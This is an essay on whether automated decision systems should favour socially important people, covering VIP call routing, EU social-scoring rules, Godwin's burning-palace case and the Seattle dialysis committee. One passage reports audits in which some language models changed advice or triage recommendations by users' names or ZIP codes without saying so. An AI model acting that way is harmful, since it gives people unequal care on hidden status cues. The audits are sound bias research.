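# Should AI decision systems give weight to a person's social importance?

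## What social importance is, and how an automated system can act on it

Hospitals, call centres, emergency services and social networks use software to decide, or help decide, whom to serve first and on what terms. Some of that software takes account of social importance, meaning a person's standing in society through role, wealth, fame or rank, as distinct from their need or the merits of their case. Moral philosophers have long asked whether anyone should favour the important. A receptionist who lets a senator skip the queue makes one choice, which the others waiting can see, whereas software can repeat that choice thousands of times, usually where the people passed over cannot see it.

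Suppose two people call a hospital's automated advice line in the same minute with the same chest pain, and give the same answers to its recorded questions. One is a retired bus driver, the other is a government minister, and only one nurse is free to talk. Should the system give any weight to the minister's position? Suppose instead that the second caller is a surgeon due to operate in an hour, or the owner of a company that buys care from the hospital for ten thousand employees. A reader may give a different answer in each of the three cases, even though the medical facts are the same, because "important" means something different each time and the reason for caring about it is different too.

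### Kinds of importance, and reasons to count them

Role is the work a person does, wealth is what they own, fame is how widely they are known, and rank is their place in an official order, such as a minister's or a general's. These often occur together, but a night nurse in an epidemic has an important role without wealth, fame or rank, and a lottery winner may have only wealth. The difference matters to anyone who builds a system because each kind appears in different records. Staff lists show roles, purchases and addresses suggest wealth, follower counts roughly measure fame, and directories of office-holders show rank.

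None of this is yet a reason to help anyone first. The surgeon's claim rests on instrumental value, which is the good a person can do for others in the present emergency if helped first. The standard example is a nurse who recovers and returns to work. The claim depends on a prediction that may be wrong, since the surgeon may be too ill to operate tonight or a colleague may be free to take over. It also lapses when the emergency ends. A minister directing the response to a flood could have instrumental value too, but her claim would rest on that work rather than on her title.

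Reciprocity gives people priority in return for past service or risk they accepted, so it covers even a nurse who will never work again because of an infection she caught on the ward. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sorted eight simple principles for allocating things like organs and vaccines into four families: treating everybody alike, putting the worst-off first, maximizing total benefit, and promoting or rewarding a person's usefulness to society. The last family includes instrumental value, which promotes usefulness, and reciprocity, which rewards it. They concluded that no single principle is enough and that a workable system has to combine several.

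Social worth is a person's overall value to society, past and future. Assessing it requires a standard for judging a whole life, whereas instrumental value concerns one task in one emergency. *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources*, an opinion in the American Medical Association (AMA) code of ethics, rejects social worth as a basis for allocation in favour of medical need, which includes urgency, the likelihood and length of benefit, and the change in quality of life. The AMA applies the same rule to triage, the sorting of people by urgency or expected benefit when they can't all be helped at once. The opinion also excludes "other non-medical characteristics". Read literally, this seems to rule out considering the nurse's return to work as well as the minister's title, which makes the AMA's wording hard to reconcile with the scheme of Persad and colleagues.

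The company owner's case involves money. A customer can buy priority outright, for example through a premium support contract, and the justification is that anyone who pays gets the same treatment. A firm may also favour a customer who has not paid for priority if it estimates that the customer has a high lifetime value, meaning the profit they will bring over the whole relationship.

The remaining motive is fear of what a dissatisfied person can do, such as complain to the board, sue, call a newspaper or cut a budget. Meta, for instance, cited the economic and reputational impact of mistakes when it explained its lists of prominent accounts, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*. Fear alone doesn't justify favoring someone, and the institution is the party that gains. But a defender can recast the fear as a checkable claim about consequences,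 for example that a hospital that loses its largest customer may treat fewer people next year.

Objections to all such favours usually appeal to impartiality, which means counting each person's interests equally, whoever they are and however they relate to the person deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) describes the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, in which a person is impartial toward a group in a given respect if their actions don't depend on which members gain or lose. So we can judge whether a system is impartial only after specifying the respect and the group. For example, a hospital phone line that puts its own staff first is partial toward staff, but it may still be impartial between rich and poor callers.

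Impartiality also does not require identical treatment. The encyclopedia uses legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal. Triage staff treat a patient with a heart attack very differently from one with a sprained ankle, but both patients can still count equally. The dispute is over which differences between people should be allowed to affect the outcome.

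A special obligation is a duty that someone owes to particular people because of a role, promise or relationship. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts it with the natural duties that people owe to all persons simply as persons. For example, a hospital may have promised its nurses care if they fall ill, or a firm may have signed a contract. These obligations can support putting some people first, but they do not depend on social importance itself, since a promise to a cleaner is as binding as a promise to a minister.

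### Three routes into a system

The simplest way for an automated system to act on social importance is to use a list or a flag. Someone decides in advance that certain people, or everyone in a certain category, will get different treatment, and the software identifies them by a mark in their records. Smart Routing, a call-centre product sold on the marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recognises VIP callers by details such as registered phone numbers, loyalty tiers or customer records, and moves them up the queue. Another example is an allowlist, a list of people or accounts that an automated system exempts from a rule or treats more leniently. Lists are comparatively easy to audit, at least for people who can see them, because somebody decided to include each name and an auditor can ask who. Lists also go out of date, as when a minister leaves office but her record remains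 flagged.

An automated system can use a formula to turn recorded facts about each person into a score, then act on that score. Nobody has to mark a particular person, such as a minister, as important. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that a score can be a number, a ranking or a label, so a tier such as "gold" may qualify. The designers choose which facts go into the formula but don't pick who scores highly, so the results can surprise them.

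European law bans some scores of this kind, under the name of social scoring. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, which the European Commission says include profession, income, address and type of car. It applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A bank can therefore score income to judge whether a borrower can repay, if it follows the rules on consumer credit. Using the same income figure to choose which patients to see first would raise the question of whether either condition is met.

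The third route is inference, which can happen without anyone intending it. The Commission distinguishes between characteristics that are known (given to the system as input), inferred (derived by the system from other information) and predicted (estimated from patterns). Inference often relies on a proxy, which is a recorded fact, such as a postcode or job title, that stands in for something the system was not given. Older software could use only the proxies that a designer or a statistical procedure had built in. A language model is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and can act as an assistant or decision aid. Unlike older software, it can respond to anything in the text it receives.

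Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, divide the cues about a user into names and other surface markers, writing style, and statements users make about themselves. They tested the first kind by sending three models requests for advice under Chilean names that signal higher or lower status. Most differences were small, but on employment questions GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, answered the high-status names more positively and helpfully, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 was more positive toward the low-status ones. In the experiments in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), models' answers also varied with the user's writing style, even on factual questions. More explicit cues tend to have larger effects, as *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found, although people seldom state their group membership so explicitly in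 real use.

A postcode alone can act as a proxy for social status. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and changed only the US ZIP code. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 75.1% of runs for the poorer codes and 63.7% for the richer ones, and the gap ran in the same direction in all six pairs of neighbourhoods. A model that reacts to status therefore does not always favour the well-off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect. None of the 2,100 Gemini answers mentioned income, location or the code itself, so an auditor reading the explanations would have missed the gap, which Wong found by counting outcomes.

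Removing every status cue is no easy remedy, because many of these cues also carry useful information. Abeliuk and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that she is "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm", which signals high status but also helps the model give her relevant advice. They note that current methods for reducing bias cannot distinguish a response to her status from a sensible adaptation to her job.

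### Four kinds of favour

An automated system that identifies someone as important can respond in several different ways. These responses leave different people worse off, so they require different justifications.

The simplest way for an automated system to act on social importance is to give a person an earlier place in the queue. Dialpad's *Queue Priority* (2026), which describes a feature of the company's telephone software, uses VIP access as its example. Calls in a high-priority queue come first "regardless of their wait time". AWS's *Flow block in Connect Customer*, a page in the manual for Amazon's call-centre software, describes two ways to move an individual caller. A company can change the caller's priority number, which starts at 5 and is highest at 1, or add seconds to the caller's time in the queue, so that the contact is treated as "artificially older" when calls are routed.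 For example, a VIP who joins with 60 extra seconds goes ahead of three people who have waited 50, 40 and 30 seconds.

Moving someone up a queue delays the people they overtake, and how much justification this favour needs depends on how the delay affects them. Callers to a shop's helpline may only be annoyed by a longer wait, but a person waiting for an ambulance can die. Where the supply may run out, as with vaccine doses or intensive-care beds, an earlier place can decide who gets anything at all. Instrumental value fits this favour well, because the nurse does more good if she recovers sooner.

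The software can give a customer better service without giving them faster service. According to AWS's reference page for *UpdateContactRoutingData*, the command that changes a caller's routing, a company can reserve a call for one named agent, or for agents with a top rating in some skill, without moving the call forward in the queue. Other customers may lose nothing if the VIP's own payments fund the extra service, but they do lose if the best agents are few and VIPs take up their time. It therefore matters a great deal whether everyone else still gets decent service. The European Commission places an online shop's privileges for good customers, such as refunds without returning the goods, outside the social-scoring ban partly because other users still have the ordinary returns process. It also warns that preferential treatment can fall under the ban, since preferring some people implies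 treating others less favourably, and gives priority for housing as an example. Payment is a common reason for better service in a shop, but it is much harder to justify priority for public housing that way.

A system can also decide important people's cases more carefully. It applies the same rule to them but adds a check, such as a second reader, a senior doctor or a human review of a machine's verdict, to reduce mistakes. In content moderation the mistake is often a false positive, where a platform flags or removes a post that breaks no rule. A defender can argue that some mistakes do more harm than others, since wrongly removing a health agency's post during an outbreak harms everyone who needed to read it. But that argument depends on how many people an error would hurt, and fame is at best a rough guide to that number. Everyone also has a claim to an accurate decision, unlike the best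 agent on a helpline, so anyone who reserves extra care for some people has to explain why the others must live with more errors. The extra review can also do harm if a post that does break the rules stays up in the meantime.

Exemption from a rule goes furthest, because any resulting harm falls on the people the rule protects. If a platform lets a celebrity post threats that it would remove from anyone else, the target of the threats bears the harm. Exemptions are usually defended by appeal to the rule's own purpose. An ambulance may pass a red light because traffic law exists to protect life, and the exemption serves that end. The moral philosopher Brad Hooker, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that someone fails to apply a rule impartially when they are guided by a partiality that conflicts with the distinctions the rule makes pivotal. By that test, an official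 can apply the ambulance exemption with complete impartiality, but a moderator cannot impartially spare a celebrity under a rule that never mentions celebrities. Writing an exception for the celebrity into the rule would pass Hooker's test, but the question would then be whether the people subject to the rule have reason to accept it.

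## Godwin's burning palace: impartiality and special obligations

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), the English philosopher William Godwin described a thought experiment that philosophers still cite. The palace of François Fénelon, archbishop of Cambrai, is burning, and a rescuer has time to save either Fénelon or his chambermaid. Fénelon has just conceived *Telemachus*, a novel meant to teach its readers virtue. Godwin argued that the rescuer should save Fénelon, even if the chambermaid is the rescuer's own mother. He thought this answer followed from strict impartiality, so the case is a good test of whether impartiality forbids giving any weight to a person's importance.

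### From impartial justice to the archbishop

Godwin set out the argument in a chapter called "Of Justice", which in the third edition belongs to Godwin's *Principals of Society* (1797), the second book of the work. By then he had turned the chambermaid into a valet and the mother into a father, but the reasoning is the same:

1. Justice is impartial treatment in matters of happiness. It depends on the properties of the person helped and on what the helper is able to do, and on nothing else.
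2. A rescue affects more people than the one who gets out, because everybody is connected with a whole society and in some sense with all of mankind.
3. When only one person can live, the rescuer should therefore prefer the life that will do most for the general good.
4. Fénelon, if he lives, will write *Telemachus*. The novel will cure thousands of readers of some error or vice, and each of them will go on to improve others.
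5. The servant will do nothing comparable.
6. So the rescuer should save Fénelon.

Godwin never states the fifth step outright or defends it. He assumes that a servant's life does not affect other people enough to matter.

Godwin applied the conclusion to everyone involved, including the valet, who "ought to have chosen to die". He thought kinship changed nothing either, because "my father" describes a relation to the rescuer and not a property of the man in the fire. "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", he asked, that could overturn an impartial truth? To the reply that a son owes his father gratitude, he answered that a benefactor deserves esteem for having helped a human being, no matter whom. Otherwise, he argued, two people could both be right in ranking their own benefactor above the other's. This answer is weak because the son needn't claim that his father is the better man,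 only that he owes his father more.

Lamb (2006) points out in *The Foundations of Godwinian Impartiality* that Godwin gives a separate reason for saving Fénelon before he mentions the novel's readers. Godwin argues that a man is worth more than a beast because he is capable of "a more refined and genuine happiness", and that the archbishop is worth more than his valet in the same way. Lamb takes this as an appeal to moral worth that doesn't depend on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000) reads the judgement as consequentialist, so that some people have a higher value if and only if they contribute more. Godwin's wording favours Lamb's reading, since he introduces the general good as "another ground of preference".

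The difference matters to anyone who wants to turn Godwin's argument into a formula. Ranking people by how refined their happiness is means judging their social worth. The benefit to readers is closer to instrumental value, though not quite the same, because the novel doesn't help anyone else in the fire, whereas a nurse who recovers can treat other victims of the same epidemic.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Godwin held that birth and rank must not affect how anyone treats a person, and he wanted to leave the field open to "talents and virtue". If the general good decides the case, Fénelon is rescued because of the book he will write. An archbishop with no book to write, and nothing else to contribute, would have no better claim to rescue than the chambermaid.

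### What Godwin took back

Most of the objections to Godwin's example concerned the mother. Samuel Parr, a clergyman and scholar, attacked Godwin's universal benevolence in a sermon before the Lord Mayor of London in 1800. That year Godwin listed the "unqualified condemnation of the private affections" among the three main errors of his book. He answered Parr in *Thoughts Occasioned By The Perusal Of Dr. Parr's Spital Sermon* (1801), where he separated the motive of an action from the criterion that shows whether it is virtuous. He now said that parents should look after their children out of love, not because they have worked out that it serves the general good, but that the general good remains the test of whether they act well.

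In 1801 Godwin conceded that a rescuer who saves his father from the fire without hesitation shows a feeling "pregnant with a thousand good and commendable actions". The good of saving Fénelon must then be weighed against the good of the habit that the rescuer would have to violate, and Godwin didn't say which is greater. He also regretted his choice of example, since the benefits of a book are too remote to move most readers. He thought he should have used a statesman whose survival kept a nation from tyranny. The encyclopedia concludes that he never abandoned the case. That is true of his criterion, but his verdict on the father was much less firm in 1801 than in 1793.

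### Counting everybody once

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". Godwin's argument is compatible with it. Suppose each life in the fire is worth L, and n readers each gain a small benefit b from the novel. Saving the servant then secures L, while saving Fénelon secures L + nb. His life has the same value as hers in this sum, and the difference comes from the readers, who also count for one each. If she were the only support of six children, and he were never going to finish the novel, the same method would probably favor saving her.

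Bentham's dictum forbids valuing Fénelon's life at kL, with k greater than one, because of who he is. Impartiality in this sense allows a person's importance to count only through its effects on other people. Two ranking formulas might both put the archbishop first, one by adding estimated benefits to others and the other by multiplying his own interests by his status. Only the first formula is impartial in this sense, and an auditor who sees only the order of the queue can't tell which formula produced it.

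Even so, the dictum is a weak safeguard. Mill's explanation of it, which Lamb quotes, says that one person's happiness counts as much as another's "with proper allowance made for kind", and someone could use that allowance to give extra weight to Godwin's "more refined" happiness. The dictum also allows a person's interests to be outweighed by the total. Crossley (1990) notes in *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* that commentators usually take it as a reminder to leave nobody's interests out of the calculation, a requirement that Godwin's example meets even though the servant dies.

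### Objections to adding up

Perhaps the readers' losses shouldn't be added together at all. The philosopher John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that losses to different people don't combine into one larger loss. If five people drown, each of them loses a life, but nobody loses five lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his view with a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others. Taurek would have her flip a coin, which gives all six a 50% chance. A policy of saving the five would leave the lone swimmer with no chance. Applied to the palace, his argument gives the readers' losses no weight, because none of them stands to lose anything like a life.

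Most philosophers find Taurek's view too strong. A coin flip seems fair when one person is in danger on each side, but if a second person is added to one side, a rescuer who still flips the coin acts as if that person made no difference. It's possible, though, to reject Taurek's view and still resist Godwin's. Frances Kamm, a critic of Taurek, imagined a choice between saving one person and saving another while also curing a third person's sore throat. She thought it wrong to let the sore throat decide who lives, and many who would count lives against lives agree with her. On that view, a great many small benefits to readers can't decide who lives either. This objection is strongest against favoring people who bring small benefits to a large public, such as entertainers, and much weaker against favoring a surgeon who will save ten lives next week.

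Taurek made an exception relevant to public services. A coast guard captain who can evacuate only one part of an island may have to go where most people are, because the islanders share a claim to the boat and would have agreed to that policy beforehand. This reasoning doesn't easily support priority for important people, because the islanders don't know in advance where on the island they will be, while a chambermaid already knows that she isn't an archbishop. She might well agree to a policy of treating nurses first, since a nurse may later treat her. It's harder to see why she would agree to a general preference for distinguished people.

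John Broome's "Fairness" (1990) can accommodate both Godwin's calculation of benefits and the objection to it. Broome distinguished claims, which are duties owed to the person who would benefit, from other reasons for giving someone a good. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When claims are equal and the good is indivisible, a lottery at least gives each claimant an equal chance. Fénelon's novel is a reason to save him, but the rescuer doesn't owe him rescue because of it, so it doesn't strengthen his claim, and saving him without a lottery is unfair to the servant.

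On Broome's account, putting a more useful person first can be unfair and still be right, because a large enough benefit can outweigh fairness. A hospital that puts a surgeon first for good reasons still treats the next patient somewhat unfairly, and a small advantage in usefulness isn't enough to justify that. When the advantage is small, software can easily hold a lottery instead. It is hard to decide what gives someone a claim. A hospital also owes treatment to a nurse's future patients, so in her case part of what looks like mere usefulness may be their claims to treatment.

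Relational egalitarians have a different objection, because they hold that equality is mainly about how people stand toward one another and only secondarily about who gets how much. Elizabeth Anderson, who set out the view in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), later described hierarchies of standing, in which institutions give more weight to the interests of people higher up. Niko Kolodny, in work on social equality and democracy, counts it as one mark of inferiority when people with traits such as wealth or lineage generally receive greater consideration because of them. Godwin clearly expresses such a hierarchy when he says that the archbishop is "further removed from the state of a mere animal."

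Both philosophers are concerned with lasting relations, not isolated choices. A single rescue hardly creates a caste system, and putting pregnant women at the front of a queue doesn't place everyone else beneath them. The objection is therefore strongest against a flag that follows someone from one encounter to the next and isn't tied to any task. It is weaker against priority that a nurse has only during an epidemic. It also can't fully account for the servant's complaint in the palace, which is surely more about burning to death than about being insulted.

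### The rescuer's role and the victim's role

Bernard Williams attacked the demand for impartial justification itself. In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams said, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough.

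Godwin gave a partial answer in 1801. He didn't require a man helping his own child to keep the general good constantly in mind, but he wanted a virtuous person to recall that criterion often and to keep love within the limits it sets. In *William Godwin and the defence of impartialist ethics*, Singer, Cannold and Kuhse (1995) concluded that the modern debate adds little to the earlier one. Williams, however, did add a doubt that a person can have deep attachments and also regard them as subject to an impersonal standard.

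Neither side of this argument gives much support for having a hospital's software favour a minister. Common sense permits people to favour their families, but software has no family, and common sense requires judges and officials to be impartial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Brian Barry's complaint that consequentialism extends to all of life a standard suited to "judges and bureaucrats acting in their official capacities". Systems that sort patients or applicants for a public body do the work of those officials, so the case for impartiality is least disputed there.

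Roles create special obligations, but the word "role" covers two unrelated reasons for putting someone first. One is the role of the person or institution deciding. A doctor owes her patients care that she doesn't owe a colleague's patients, a firm owes its customers what it sold them, and a state owes its citizens protection that it doesn't owe everyone on earth. The other is the role of the person who needs help, as when a rescuer favours a nurse because she can treat others or a president because the country depends on her decisions.

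Changing one fact at a time helps separate special obligations from social importance as reasons to help someone. A doctor has a special duty to her patient, whatever the patient's job, but a passing stranger does not. If a president's survival really matters to millions, every rescuer has a reason to save her that lasts only while she is in office. A bodyguard has both kinds of reason to protect a serving president. An ambulance dispatcher has at most the reason based on her importance, because nobody hired him to put her safety above that of other callers.

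Confusing special obligations with social importance produces bad arguments for VIP treatment. "We have a duty to our patients, and the senator is our patient" is true, but it gives the senator no priority over the bus driver in the next bed, who is also a patient. A hospital that favours a donor may speak of its obligations to him, but it owes him only thanks unless it promised him faster care. The nurse is a harder case because both reasons can apply to her. If her hospital promised to look after staff who fall ill at work, the promise also covers the cleaner and a nurse who will never return to the ward. If the reason is her usefulness, priority also extends to a nurse employed by another hospital, but not necessarily to the cleaner or the nurse who won't return. A hospital needs to specify which reason its "staff first" policy is based on before anyone can program it.

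### Rules that ignore status

A consequentialist can accept Godwin's criterion and still want rescuers to ignore status. Rule consequentialists judge rules by the good they would do if people generally adopted them, and judge actions by whether they follow the best rules. Godwin comes close to this view when he worries about damaging a good habit. A rule consequentialist would therefore ask what would happen if everyone followed the rule "save the more valuable person".

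People who applied Godwin's criterion would often choose wrongly. The rescuer in the palace has to know that Fénelon will finish the novel, that it will do readers good, and that the servant's life will contain nothing as valuable. Godwin stipulated all this, but nobody at a real fire could find it out. Even a committee with weeks to deliberate would struggle, as the one that chose dialysis patients in Seattle did. Godwin remarked that an honest mistake is excusable but still a mistake. This defends his criterion well, but it doesn't help anyone choose a procedure.

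People with money and connections would also collect whatever titles or memberships the rule rewarded, and those who defined value would tend to define it in a way that included themselves. Anyone who expected a low rating would have reason to stay away or lie. Sensible patients, for example, would tell a doctor less if the doctor might be estimating their worth.

These arguments leave room for narrow exceptions. An exception for nurses during an epidemic relies on a fact that staff can check, has a purpose people can understand, and can end on a known date. It might do more good than strict blindness. Critics ask why anyone should follow a status-blind rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. If the rule-maker adds an exception for each such case, the rule ends up permitting exactly what case-by-case calculation would. Brad Hooker replies that the effort of teaching a rule counts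 against it, and people can't learn a code with ten thousand exceptions. That reply is weaker for software, which can easily follow that many.

Random error does not become a stronger objection to estimating social importance because one automated rule may decide millions of cases. Suppose a system guesses which of two patients will do more for others and is right 55% of the time. Over a million choices, it would pick the more useful patient about 550,000 times, compared with about 500,000 for a coin toss. At least on Godwin's terms, these small advantages add up to a reliable gain, which counts in favour of estimating.

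Bias doesn't average out in the same way. If the system undervalues unpaid carers because no payroll lists them, carers will lose again and again. A caller slighted by one receptionist may do better with the next, whose prejudices are different, but a single formula used everywhere will treat that caller the same way each time. The system also won't easily learn from its mistakes, because there is no record of what the person it left behind would have done.

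Godwin's main defence also fails at scale. He told Parr that a choice like the one in the palace would "scarcely happen once in the history of an age", and that deciding it either way could therefore do no harm to ordinary affections. A ranking rule in a hospital or a call centre applies every day, and people find out about it and change their behaviour. Its designer cannot weigh a single act against the habit, because every choice the software makes is part of the habit. The arguments from gaming and lost trust therefore get stronger as the number of cases grows, as does the relational objection to lasting hierarchy.

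An institution might hope to avoid the loss of trust by keeping its list secret. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, accepted that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. But secrecy keeps the people who were passed over from challenging a bad estimate, and if the list leaks, they will have reason to resent both the ranking and the concealment.

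## The Seattle dialysis committee: ranking patients by social worth

In the 1960s, seven Seattle residents sat on a committee that chose patients for the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center, which could not treat everyone who needed dialysis. Their choices resembled the one in Godwin's palace, but the patients were real and nobody could know their futures. The committee is the best-known attempt to ration a treatment by social worth, and according to *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010), some scholars date the birth of modern bioethics to the argument it started.

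The shortage arose because the treatment was new. Each connection to an earlier dialysis machine destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors used the machines only for people whose kidneys would soon recover. In March 1960 a team led by Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, fitted a U-shaped Teflon tube into the arm of Clyde Shields, a dying machinist. Staff could now connect him repeatedly through the tube, and he lived eleven more years. The center opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients.

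### How the center chose

Doctors screened the candidates first. Alexander (1962), in the *Life* magazine article that made the committee famous, reported that kidney failure killed about 100,000 Americans a year and that only one in 50 of them was a suitable candidate. The doctors also advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45. Their reasons were mostly medical, since older patients tend to develop other illnesses and nobody knew whether a child could grow on the restricted diet. But they also thought it would be a mistake to accept children and then have to turn away heads of families. The doctors were therefore judging whose death would hurt other people more before the lay committee had seen any files.

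The county medical society appointed the committee: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. The members worked unpaid and anonymously, and they chose not to learn the patients' names. The doctors gave them no guidelines. At their first meeting they considered choosing patients by drawing straws. They then limited treatment to residents of Washington state, whose taxes had paid for the research, and listed the factors they would weigh: age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation, past performance, future potential and references.

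Alexander pieced together one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates. The housewife thought the chemist and the accountant could offer society most, because they were the best educated. The surgeon took a small businessman's church work as a sign of character, and the lawyer remarked that it would also help the man endure a lingering death. The labor leader argued that a widow with three children would remarry more easily than one with six. The committee chose the businessman, who had three children, and an aircraft worker with six. They passed over the chemist, the accountant and a mother of two whose husband couldn't afford to move the family to Seattle.

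The committee asked both what a patient would contribute by living and what burden his death would leave, so it didn't simply pick the most distinguished people. The two questions often favored different patients. A man with savings and a good job might contribute more, but his family would also cope better without him. Alexander concluded that a candidate had the best chance if he had many children and no money, and fell ill when few others were dying of the same disease. Even the lawyer, who believed in rewarding contribution, wasn't sure he would give more weight to a great symphony than to the needs of a woman with six children.

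Money also mattered more directly. Sanford reports that patients had to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton raised the sum for a young milkman through pancake breakfasts and bake sales, while a war veteran withdrew his application because he didn't want his neighbors' charity. An anonymous committee can't do much about this kind of favoritism, because it happens before the committee receives the file.

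Christopher Blagg, a former director of the center, estimates in University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole* that the committee considered 80 medically suitable people between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60. By these figures, the medical screening excluded far more people than the committee did. Increased funding eventually ended the need to choose between patients. Sanford writes that by 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations covered every suitable patient referred to the center. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law extending Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure. The program cost $229 million in 1974 and $23.9 billion in 2007.

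### Contribution or chance

Scribner (2002) wrote that the committee's members decided by "the social and community values that they shared". David Sanders, a psychiatrist, and Jesse Dukeminier, a law professor, objected to that standard. In their law review article "Medical Advance and Legal Lag", they accused the committee of using a "middle-class suburban value system" and called the Pacific Northwest "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau, the author of *Walden*, would have done badly on nearly every item of the list, since he never married, had no children, worked irregularly and went to jail over a tax.

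Sanders and Dukeminier accepted that doctors might need broad discretion while dialysis was experimental. After that, they thought, almost any fixed criterion would be better than comparing candidates' worth case by case. Blagg answers the charge of class bias by saying that money and machines were so short that somebody had to choose. Patients did have to be selected, but the committee could have used a lottery.

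The philosopher Nicholas Rescher defended counting social worth openly. His article "The Allocation of Exotic Medical Lifesaving Therapy" (1969) proposes comparing patients on five points, which Queensborough Community College's *The Allocation of Resources* lists as the relative likelihood of success, life expectancy, family role, potential future contribution and past services. If too many candidates remained, the choice among them would be random. Rescher thought society could seek a return on treatment because it was investing scarce resources, and that it also owed something to people who had served it. His scheme is more orderly than Seattle's, but someone still has to decide what counts as a contribution, which was the problem in Thoreau's case.

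In 1970, the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey and the religious ethicist James Childress both replied that doctors should identify the medically suitable patients and then let a lottery or a queue decide among them. In "Who Shall Live When Not All Can Live?" Childress argued that ranking patients by usefulness reduces them to their social roles. He argued that random selection gives each patient an equal chance and lets patients trust their doctors, who aren't also assessing their worth. Patients who aren't chosen can attribute it to bad luck rather than to a judgment that they matter less. Ramsey, in *The Patient as Person*, doubted that a society with many purposes could agree on whose contribution was greater. He made an exception for disasters, when a community may have one overriding purpose and some of the injured can help the rest.

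One hospital did use a lottery. *91 Patients selected for dialysis* describes how staff at the Los Angeles County–USC Medical Center put the names of all eligible patients into a hat and drew until the program was full, keeping the remaining names for later draws. But they excluded alcoholics and criminals, and they required evidence that patients could cooperate with treatment, which staff judged by whether patients kept medical appointments. A willing patient who couldn't leave work might miss appointments, so the eligibility rules could make the selection less impartial.

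Persad and colleagues credit lotteries with being quick, hard to corrupt and requiring little information. They object that a lottery alone can't distinguish someone who would gain 40 years from someone who would gain four months. Ramsey and Childress could deal with at least the extreme cases through the medical screening. Marc Basson described a harder case in 1979. On the eve of a third world war, a top diplomat has a 48% chance of benefiting from a treatment and another patient has a 55% chance. Basson thought it might well be reasonable to choose the diplomat, and most people would probably agree. But this case is close to the emergency for which Ramsey had already made an exception, and it gives little help in choosing between an accountant and an aircraft worker.

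### What a ranking expresses

In a survey cited in *Meaning, medicine and merit* (Mogensen, 2019), 87% of respondents strongly opposed giving some patients priority in public health care for their contributions to society. Many people feel that this practice violates equality. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to find a theory of equality that explains why, and found this surprisingly difficult.

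In his example, Arkady and Baruq would each gain 2 units of well-being from a treatment that only one can have. Arkady starts at 4 and Baruq at 2. Treating Arkady would also raise Cathy and Desmond from 0 to 1 each. The four people end up at 6, 2, 1 and 1 if Arkady is treated, and at 4, 4, 0 and 0 if Baruq is. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality on which lower means more equal, is 0.40 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. Favoring the more useful and better-off man can therefore make the overall distribution more equal, so an egalitarian can't assume that priority for useful people increases inequality. The example isn't decisive, though, because the gaps between each pair of people add up to 16 either way, and the coefficient is lower when Arkady is treated only because total well-being is 10 instead of 8.

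Mogensen concludes that the egalitarian objection concerns what such a ranking expresses. A practice can take on the meaning of a better-known one it resembles, whatever its designers intend. Giving priority to gifted surgeons and high earners resembles the rewards of a meritocracy, which many people think the talented deserve. In a country like Britain, access to health care is also part of being an equal citizen, so ranking patients by usefulness presents some citizens as more deserving than others.

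He calls objections of this kind "both powerful and flimsy". They are powerful because people care intensely about their standing, but flimsy because they depend on what the practice means in a particular place, which can change, and not on anything wrong with the practice itself. He thinks the objection doesn't apply to a private donor choosing whom to help abroad. Even for public hospitals, he leaves open whether it outweighs the benefits of ranking.

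The Seattle case is a problem for Mogensen's account, which ties the objection to countries with comprehensive public health care. The United States in 1962 had no such system, yet American critics attacked the committee fiercely. Perhaps dialysis had a similar symbolic meaning there. But Sanders and Dukeminier also complained that seven people were mistaking their own way of life for social value, and that complaint doesn't depend on symbolism. Mogensen's examples stipulate who will benefit whom, but the committee had to guess, and its state official admitted that members were deciding "on a virtually intuitive basis."

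A patient passed over because of a hidden score seems to have a complaint about equality even before she finds out. Mogensen, however, leans toward the view that a demeaning message wrongs people only if someone also takes offence. On that view, a hospital could avoid the objection by hiding its ranking inside software.

Mogensen is also too quick to doubt that a lottery partly satisfies people's claims to a good by giving them an equal chance of it. He argues that a defendant who loses a coin toss for a fair trial has received no part of a fair trial. But a court can give every defendant a fair trial, so tossing a coin for one is a needless wrong. The Seattle center didn't have enough treatment to go around, and a chance of it was the most it could offer everyone who needed it.

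### A modern defence

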